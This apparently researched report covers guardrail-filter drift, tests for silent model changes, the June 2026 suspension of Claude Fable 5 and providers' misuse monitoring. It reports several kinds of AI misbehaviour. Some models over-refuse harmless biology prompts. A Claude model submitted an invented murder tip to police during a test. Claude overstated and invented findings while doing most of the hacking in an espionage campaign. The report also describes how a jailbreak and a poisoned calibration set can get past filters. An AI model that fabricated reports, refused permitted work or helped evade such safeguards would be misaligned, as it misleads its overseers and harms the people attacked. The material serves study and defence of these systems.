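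Hurried changes are harder to study, but one experiment approximates them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes (filters that read a model's internal activity) to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version without adjusting the probes. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. A common quality score, which measures whether harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, hardly changed, so an engineer in a hurry who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

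Resetting the filter's threshold using a stored set of harmless prompts brought the error rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first part of the study. However, when Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with carefully chosen harmful ones, the repaired filter caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. An insider who can edit the stored prompts could therefore weaken the filter without having access to the filter itself.

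The software around a filter can also fail. During Sharma and colleagues' first test, a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until they found the error. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes another commercial filter, recommends having colleagues review each new version as a configuration change.

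### Changes in ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would score on an even mix. This was partly because the June version responded less well to instructions to reason step by step. The older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task.

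An early version of the study tested the model only on primes. When Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried composite numbers, the decline disappeared. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), they found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite", which suggests that both were guessing. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they distinguish capability, which a model gains in its initial training, from behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) saw no evidence of lost capability and thought that slightly different prompts would elicit it again. The revised figures include both primes and composites and still show a fall, but the model's weaker response to step-by-step instructions fits their explanation.

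The distinction matters less to a company that has built software on the model, because a program that expects answers in a particular form will break when the form changes, even if the model is as capable as before. Code from both models became less likely to run between March and June, although *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* notes that the researchers did not check whether the code did what they had asked.

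Refusals are easier to compare than mathematical skill. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts, running each prompt five times. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved alike. Version 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, of which 21 were harmless and two borderline, but it refused no more of the harmful ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), however, found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors. The developers had announced all these versions, so the researchers knew when to test for changes.

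### A test for whether two models are the same

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a few changed answers are weak evidence that the model itself has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a two-sample test. A customer uses the same prompts to collect one batch of answers from a trusted source, such as the original weights or the service as it was last month, and a second batch from today's service. The null hypothesis is that both batches come from the same probability distribution.

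The customer then needs a number for how far apart the batches are. One standard choice, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses any measure of similarity between two pieces of text, such as the share of positions at which their characters match. In its squared form it is:

- D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

S(A, B) is the average similarity between an answer in batch A and one in batch B, and S(A, A) and S(B, B) are the averages within each batch. If the same model produced both batches, answers should resemble each other as much across the batches as within them, so D should be close to zero.

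To see how large D can get by chance, the customer shuffles all the answers, splits them into two new batches, recalculates D and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, the customer rejects the null hypothesis. Suppose a model answered "yes" to a question 60 times out of 100 last month and 40 times out of 100 today. Fewer than one shuffle in a hundred would produce a gap that wide, so the service has very probably changed.

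A 5% threshold is too loose for constant monitoring, because a daily test of an unchanged model would give about 18 false alarms a year. A test that finds no change, on the other hand, may have used too few answers to detect one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, considers a hypothetical rise in a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% level, a tester would need roughly 4,000 answers from each version, and more if the judge of the answers makes mistakes. Kaplan recommends first measuring how much an unchanged model varies, then altering a model by known amounts to find the smallest change the test can detect. In Kaplan's experiments, a single overall score would have missed a change that affected only some kinds of behaviour.

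### Audits of live services

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports the broadest survey of this kind. Some APIs reveal the probability the model gave each token, and small changes to a model affect these probabilities before they affect the text. The researchers requested one token an hour from 189 addresses at ten providers for more than four months. They reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running average, which makes chance alarms unlikely. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 addresses. When they asked about some of them, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

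Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The published weights stay fixed, but a company that hosts them may compress them or change the software that runs them.

Many services return only text, not token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for these services that searches for prompts on which the model gives two next tokens almost equal probability. A tiny change in the weights can visibly alter the answers to these prompts. In laboratory tests, the method performed about as well as those that use probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

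A deceptive provider could try to recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test whose queries form no recognisable pattern. But it needs an authentic copy of the model for comparison, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) instead used the official service as its reference and applied Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test to unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official model's on mathematics and science questions. A reseller that passes the test may still substitute another model on untested prompts.

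Customers of a cloud-only model have no independent copy to test against. They can detect a change by comparing today's answers with their own old records, but the answers alone seldom show whether the provider altered the weights, the system prompt or a filter. The provider's documents may not show this either. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that published safety evaluations may describe a different version from the one customers are using.

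Changes that affect few requests are the hardest to detect. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that a hidden safeguard limiting Fable 5's help with building advanced AI would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester sending random ordinary requests would need about 10,000 to have a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once, and might not notice that the answer was weaker. Anthropic later apologised, made the safeguard visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

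*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers treat a new model version like any other software update, testing it themselves and refusing it if it fails. This works while the provider still offers the old version. If the provider changes a filter for everyone at once, customers cannot keep the old version and can only test the change afterwards.

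## The worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for all customers worldwide because of a US government order. It switched off Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, at the same time. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with a stricter filter. These events were an unplanned test of both a remote shutdown and a hurried safeguard update on a model already in public use. Times below are US Eastern.

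| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary about a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1:00pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic |
| 12 June, 8:50pm | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page |
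| 12 June, 9:26pm | AWS tells its customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department allows approved US organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with other companies' clouds to follow |

### The warning and the order

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to get past its cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and that officials urged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all developers' frontier models were a concern. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its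 models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

Accounts of the next day conflict. The source at Anthropic told Axios that the 1pm call was about a "national security threat" that officials did not describe. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to get the model withdrawn. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A source close to the company denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Most of these people are unnamed and have a stake in the story, but in both accounts the models stayed online until the government issued a legal order.

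Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required the company to obtain a licence before providing Mythos or Fable models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). In the letter, he cited laws meant to keep civilian technology away from the intelligence services of hostile militaries, and warned of criminal and civil penalties.

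An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks (*Scoop*, 12 June 2026). The administration already distrusted Anthropic. Some weeks earlier, it had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign telecommunications company with suspected links to China had access to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have influenced when the government issued the order more than why it did so.

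### From one letter to every customer

Lutnick's letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving US citizens and permanent residents, but the company suspended the model worldwide because it could not reliably identify them. People sign up to a cloud service with an email address, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that sign-up does not include a question about nationality and that anyone can disguise their location with a virtual private network. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Even a perfect nationality check would not have stopped an American from passing the model's answers to somebody else.

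Anthropic had recently made a much narrower cut-off, ending the telecommunications company's access to Mythos at the government's request. It did so quickly, according to a source close to Anthropic. Anthropic had approved each organisation that used Mythos individually, so it could remove just one, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public. How precisely an operator can cut off access depends on what it already knows about its customers, and Anthropic had never collected the one customer detail it needed to apply this order more narrowly.

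Anthropic acted quickly, announcing the suspension about three and a half hours after the letter arrived, according to *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), Pulsetic's copy of the company's status entry. On Bedrock, Anthropic had to ask AWS to withdraw the models. The AWS notice, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), followed 36 minutes later. These are the times of the announcements, and the models may have gone fully offline somewhat earlier or later. Axios reported that users were losing access by about 10pm.

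The technical work probably took less than three and a half hours. Anthropic executives spent part of the day arguing with officials, and the company had known since at least 1pm that the government wanted the models offline, so its engineers had time to prepare. Switching the models off may have taken minutes. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

Every company involved complied. Anthropic faced penalties if it kept the models running, and AWS acted on Anthropic's request. A developer outside the reach of US law could have ignored the letter. The letter would also have had no effect on a stolen copy of the weights, though none of the reporting suggests that one existed. Fable 5 did not try to avoid being switched off. Automated work that relied on the model stopped when it did, but this is little evidence of whether a shutdown would stop an AI system that had copied itself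 elsewhere or gained access to the control plane.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique in Amazon's report as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities this way and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

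Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, this particular bypass added almost no risk, because anyone could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and run it without safeguards, and no order to a US company could have prevented that.

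Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that software defenders ask every day. Security experts claimed in an open letter, reported by Fortune (2026), that AI had been finding bugs and writing working attacks at superhuman levels since the previous year.

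The government saw a much greater danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check either statement.

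Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer the government's concern, because it covers only what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's tests. An official might reasonably worry that, on a harder target, the same trick could get Fable 5, a stronger model, to do things that Kimi K2.7 cannot. Anthropic replies that it had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that the bypass unblocked only requests within this margin. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. This is some support from inside the government, though it is reported by Anthropic.

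The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way of grading a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do;
- breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
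- ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
- discoverability: how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, and low on the second if it worked only for routine code review. It might score high on discoverability, because asking a model to fix some code takes no special knowledge. The draft does not yet specify how to combine the scores, so people who weight them differently could still disagree about whether to withdraw a model. The companies writing the draft also sell the models it would be used to judge.

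For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start introducing preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A government worried about such an attack would presumably want to act before it began.

### Repair and negotiation

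Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier does so in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, and the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Anthropic has not published how many more, or how well the classifier blocks attacks that achieve the same result by other means.

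It has not said when the classifier was ready either, so the engineering time has to be estimated from surrounding events. Senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Will End*, a forecaster's post, lists two White House demands as of 18 June: a full account of the organisations that had received Mythos, which required no engineering, and safeguards close to "jailbreak-proof", which security experts consider impossible.

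By 26 June, Lutnick had found that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5 and had dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, according to a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so it probably returned earlier more because of who could use it than because of better filters.

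A day later, on 27 June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to release, while the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree. Anthropic therefore had at most 15 days to build a filter good enough for those other agencies, and at least three more days passed while others decided. Building the filter may have taken much less time, because a filter against one known technique is closer to Sangfor's retraining rounds, which take under a day, than to Anthropic's revision of its biology filter, which took several weeks.

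Negotiation and government testing therefore probably took up most of the 18 days offline. Some of the delay may also have been deliberate, to give officials time to strengthen their own systems, as one had suggested on the first night. Personal relations also seem to have mattered. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei stayed largely out of the talks to reduce friction, while the company's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick.

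CAISI reviewed the new classifier before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware, though the safeguards were still not unbreakable. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It restored Fable 5 on its own services within a day of the controls being lifted, and said that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

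### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and tells one company that it now needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two new steps in the letter. The Commerce Department treated the model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it treated remote access to the model as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the customer never receives the underlying technology.

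Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a hosted model with an ordinary compiled program. Under export rules, giving such a program to a foreigner inside the US is not a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department could respond that access to Fable 5 gives away some of the technology because a rival can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation. The essay considers this a stretch, given how the rules treat compiled programs.

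Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers the legal framework at least plausible. Export law most clearly covers a model's weights, but customers never receive those, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. Blocking all foreign access on that ground would make sense only if Anthropic's filters were failing, so the case for it depends on the disputed bypass.

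The best case for the order, made by Loveless in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. A successful attack on a bank may be irreversible, unlike an outage of a few weeks. But this argument gives governments a reason to act on weak evidence, so it matters who else checks the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

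Several members of Congress had already written to the department on 18 June. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), called the order a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole US AI industry. But doubts about the order's legality did not delay the shutdown, because Anthropic complied first and objected afterwards.

### What customers lost

According to Axios, developers' automated work stopped partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. AWS told customers they could continue with Opus 4.8, but this helped only if their software could use a different model, and they still lost the abilities for which they had chosen Fable 5. IsDown's status log (2026) shows raised error rates on Opus 4.8 a little over an hour after the suspension. Customers switching from Fable 5 may have overloaded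 the model, but the log shows similar errors a few days earlier, so the timing could be a coincidence.

The only measured effect on the market comes from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers can reach several hundred models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracked its traffic week by week in tokens:

| Week | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Share of Z.ai, maker of GLM |
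|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 June (Fable 5 released, then suspended) | 29 | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% |

According to the post, Z.ai took most of the traffic Anthropic lost. However, Z.ai would probably have gained customers anyway, because on 16 June it released GLM-5.2, a capable open-weight model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. The size of Anthropic's loss also depends on the starting week. Its traffic fell by about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable 5's release to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Even without Fable 5, that was still roughly a fifth more than in the week before the release, when traffic was about 4.6 trillion. OpenRouter's users can also change models more easily than a large company with its own contract and software built around one model.

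Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, says it suffered much more. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which the company calls the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". This is one side's claim, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the alleged harm began.

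Fable 5's short life probably limited the damage. The research firm Forrester, cited in *Quantitative Analysis*, expected direct losses to be small because businesses had not had time to build the model deeply into their systems. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be much harder, and the June suspension provides little evidence about how that would go.

Fable 5 returned with the stricter filter, and some customers had lost a promotion that was to give them the model at no extra cost until 22 June. Their subscriptions instead covered it for up to half of their weekly usage limits until 7 July, after which they had to pay with credits. The law firm Steptoe advised its readers not to let anything critical depend on a single model. It also pointed out that an order based on nationality could force an international firm to decide which of its lawyers may use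 a tool based on their citizenship.

### Reactions abroad and in the industry

The order made no exception for allies. The Next Web reports that it cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time. The order was meant to protect against misuse, but it interrupted some of the work of finding out how the models could be misused. Axios describes uncertainty among allied countries whose cyber capabilities suffered when they lost access.

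When G7 leaders met in France on 16 and 17 June, the administration refused to exempt allies, calling the idea "completely illogical", according to *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Will End*. An exemption for Britain or France would have weakened the order if the danger was that anyone could get past the safeguards, because Anthropic could not tell British or French citizens from other users. Amodei, who was at the summit, urged the leaders not to "splinter" in how they regulate AI.

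Opinion in the United States was divided, partly over how Anthropic had described its own models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" and noted that the same government favoured selling advanced AI chips to China. The security researcher Peter Girnus replied in effect that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by presenting its product as a weapon. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports both reactions.

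The order also affected OpenAI, which it did not name. Wingrove and Metz report that on 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. But OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

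## What providers' monitoring has caught and missed

A developer that sells a model only to approved partners knows roughly who is using it, but one that sells to the public has to find misuse by monitoring traffic. What outsiders know about how well this works comes mostly from providers' own reports, which describe the cases the providers caught.

### Methods and the data they need

A live classifier doesn't need data to be stored after a conversation ends, but it can miss harm that only shows up across many exchanges. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes looking for patterns in a group's behaviour instead of judging each exchange alone. This requires a provider to keep prompts and answers, or at least summaries of them, and to know which account each came from.

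Summaries can reduce how much of this material people read. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio in December 2024. It uses a model to extract the topic of each conversation, groups similar conversations, and writes a description of each group that leaves out personal details. Clio discards groups with too few users, and analysts read the remaining descriptions. The company said Clio had exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. The minimum group size protects privacy but also hides a lone attacker, so a provider looking for a small, skilled team needs records it can trace to individual accounts.

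| Method | What the provider has to store | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Live classifier | Nothing after the conversation ends | Harm spread over many harmless-looking requests |
| Pattern analysis | Prompts and answers, or summaries, linked to accounts for weeks | Activity older than the stored records |
| Group summaries such as Clio's | Conversations until the system has summarised them | Users too few to form a group |
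| Identity checks | Names, payment details, locations, sometimes company records | Misuse of a genuine customer's account |
| Human review | The flagged text, and a log of who read it | Anything that nothing flagged |
| Account bans | Details that identify a returning user | People who return as apparently new customers |

Most flags are false when misuse is rare, so people have to check them. This review is slow and requires reading what customers wrote.

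### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

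People chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group's software divided the rest into small technical tasks for copies of Claude, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, which a person then reviewed and approved in two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value.

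Anthropic says only that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could type. The case shows that monitoring can catch a very busy attacker, but it is weak evidence about whether monitoring would catch a quieter one.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them, and told the authorities and the affected organisations. It gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers had been active. Even ten days is long when a single stage of an attack takes a few hours. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, and these attackers had already taken passwords and internal data. Anthropic also found signs that they had handed their access to other teams for longer-term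 use.

The model's mistakes helped limit the damage. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Newer models may make fewer such errors. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other investigators could use to check its account.

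### The influence operations of 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two sets of ChatGPT accounts, one run from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators controlled the Social Research Center, a fake research organisation in Latin America. It claimed to study the Indian diaspora and hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though some of the work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

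The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, but also to write some fake leaked documents and audio scripts. In one report, they claimed that in May 2026 they had sent schools in Lima a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026) reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. OpenAI placed the operation in category 5 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and it was the first operation the company had disrupted at that level. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

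Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of their articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million followers on Facebook. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI put the articles in category 4 and the accompanying social media comments, which drew little response, in category 2.

Neither Antoniuk nor Bot Mutiny explains how OpenAI noticed the operations or how many accounts it closed, but the dates give a rough idea of how long the operations ran. The Iranian articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, or about 15 months, though ChatGPT may not have helped with the earliest. The Russian operators' claims began at least five months before the announcement. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators had got past its location checks before its other monitoring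 detected them.

OpenAI could ban the accounts and pass information to the authorities, but it could not control the fake centre or the articles already in print. Its investigation was probably more valuable as intelligence. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI could see into campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia because the operators did their internal paperwork in ChatGPT. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the Russian operators using its models to create the campaign's content.

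In an earlier, similar case, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) announced a ban on ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website had existed since February 2025, 18 months before the announcement. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked under experts' profiles were copied from elsewhere, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI's models had not written the website's content. The operation copies its articles and hires real researchers, so it can probably continue without ChatGPT.

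Banned users may also come back. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, June 2025) lists Storm-2035, an Iranian operation, as "recidivist" because it had returned after an earlier ban. The ban did not keep the group out, but OpenAI recognised it when it returned.

### Attacks that outsiders traced

In October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike traced a series of attacks on South Korean banks. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that at least nine banks were targeted. The attacks exposed customers' personal and credit card data, and some caused outages. CrowdStrike's evidence came from open folders on the attacker's servers, which contained configuration files and histories of Claude Code sessions.

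Those histories do not show that anyone misused a Claude model, because Claude Code is a program on the user's computer that can send requests to other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as finding that the attacker relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, probably reached through a reseller, and used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions. Any of these models' developers may have noticed something without announcing it. But each would have seen only part of the activity, and the reseller could have made it harder for DeepSeek to identify the customer.

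Artex, the attack software, was openly available, and its developer said it was for security testing. The developer withdrew it after the attacks, but the copies people already have still work, as with open-weight models.

The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports that another campaign that month reached 429 website administration panels and took more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations. The title names Claude Code, but given the Korean case, that is not enough to conclude that Anthropic's servers handled the requests. Counting misses fairly requires knowing which company's model was used.

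Providers can also be slow to notice what their own models do. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police during a test. According to Bot Mutiny, police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic was running the test itself and had no customer's privacy to protect, so lack of access is not the only reason providers miss things.

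### Gaps in what a provider can see

The Korean attacker used several companies' models, which is not unusual. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) cites a Chinese influence operator as evidence that hostile groups may use different models at different stages of their work. A provider that bans such a group may interrupt one stage while the others continue on other companies' models. Anthropic shared information about the 2025 espionage campaign with other companies, which helps with this problem, but it can share only what it has recognised as misuse.

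Resale through other clouds also splits the records of a model's use. AWS does not pass its Bedrock records to Anthropic, so if a group bought access to Claude both through Bedrock and directly from Anthropic, each company would hold only part of the record of the group's activity, and each part might look harmless. When a model runs in an isolated classified network, its developer cannot see how it is used.

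Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after responding. This leaves live classifiers as the main check on content. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it said the analysis excluded organisations with such agreements. Most of these customers are established businesses, so deliberate misuse is probably less common among them. But Anthropic says some recent misuse involved stolen business credentials, and that these cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

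The effect of each ban on total harm is uncertain, because the user may give up, open another account or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. A provider's count of closed accounts is the same in all three cases.

How long providers keep records also matters. A 30-day record covers the ten days that Anthropic needed for its espionage investigation, but it would cover only about a fifteenth of an operation as long as the Iranian one, unless the provider had flagged the activity earlier and kept the evidence.

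### Privacy and the retention rules

Most of the prompts a provider stores for monitoring come from people who have done nothing wrong. These prompts may contain source code, medical details or a lawyer's advice to a client. Stored text can leak, and a government can demand it, as the US surveillance orders to Microsoft show. A company that can examine all its customers' conversations for signs of espionage could also examine them for political opinions or trade secrets.

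These objections became more pressing on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's 30-day storage rule took effect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* states that the rule did not change storage for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations for safety purposes.

Anthropic's defence is that it limits storage and staff rarely read the text. Automated systems examine the stored text, and staff may read it only if it is flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers uses software that prevents copying, and a log they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it belongs to a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers can also hold their own encryption keys. These measures substantially limit what curious or careless employees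 can do, but they protect less against a court order, and customers have to trust that the system works as Anthropic describes.

Customers also received conflicting information about where their data would go. Anthropic wrote that data on Bedrock would stay in the customer's AWS environment, but an AWS notice quoted on Hacker Neus, a copy of a forum, warned that data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Customers who read both statements in June could not have known which to rely on. AWS has since stopped sharing the data.

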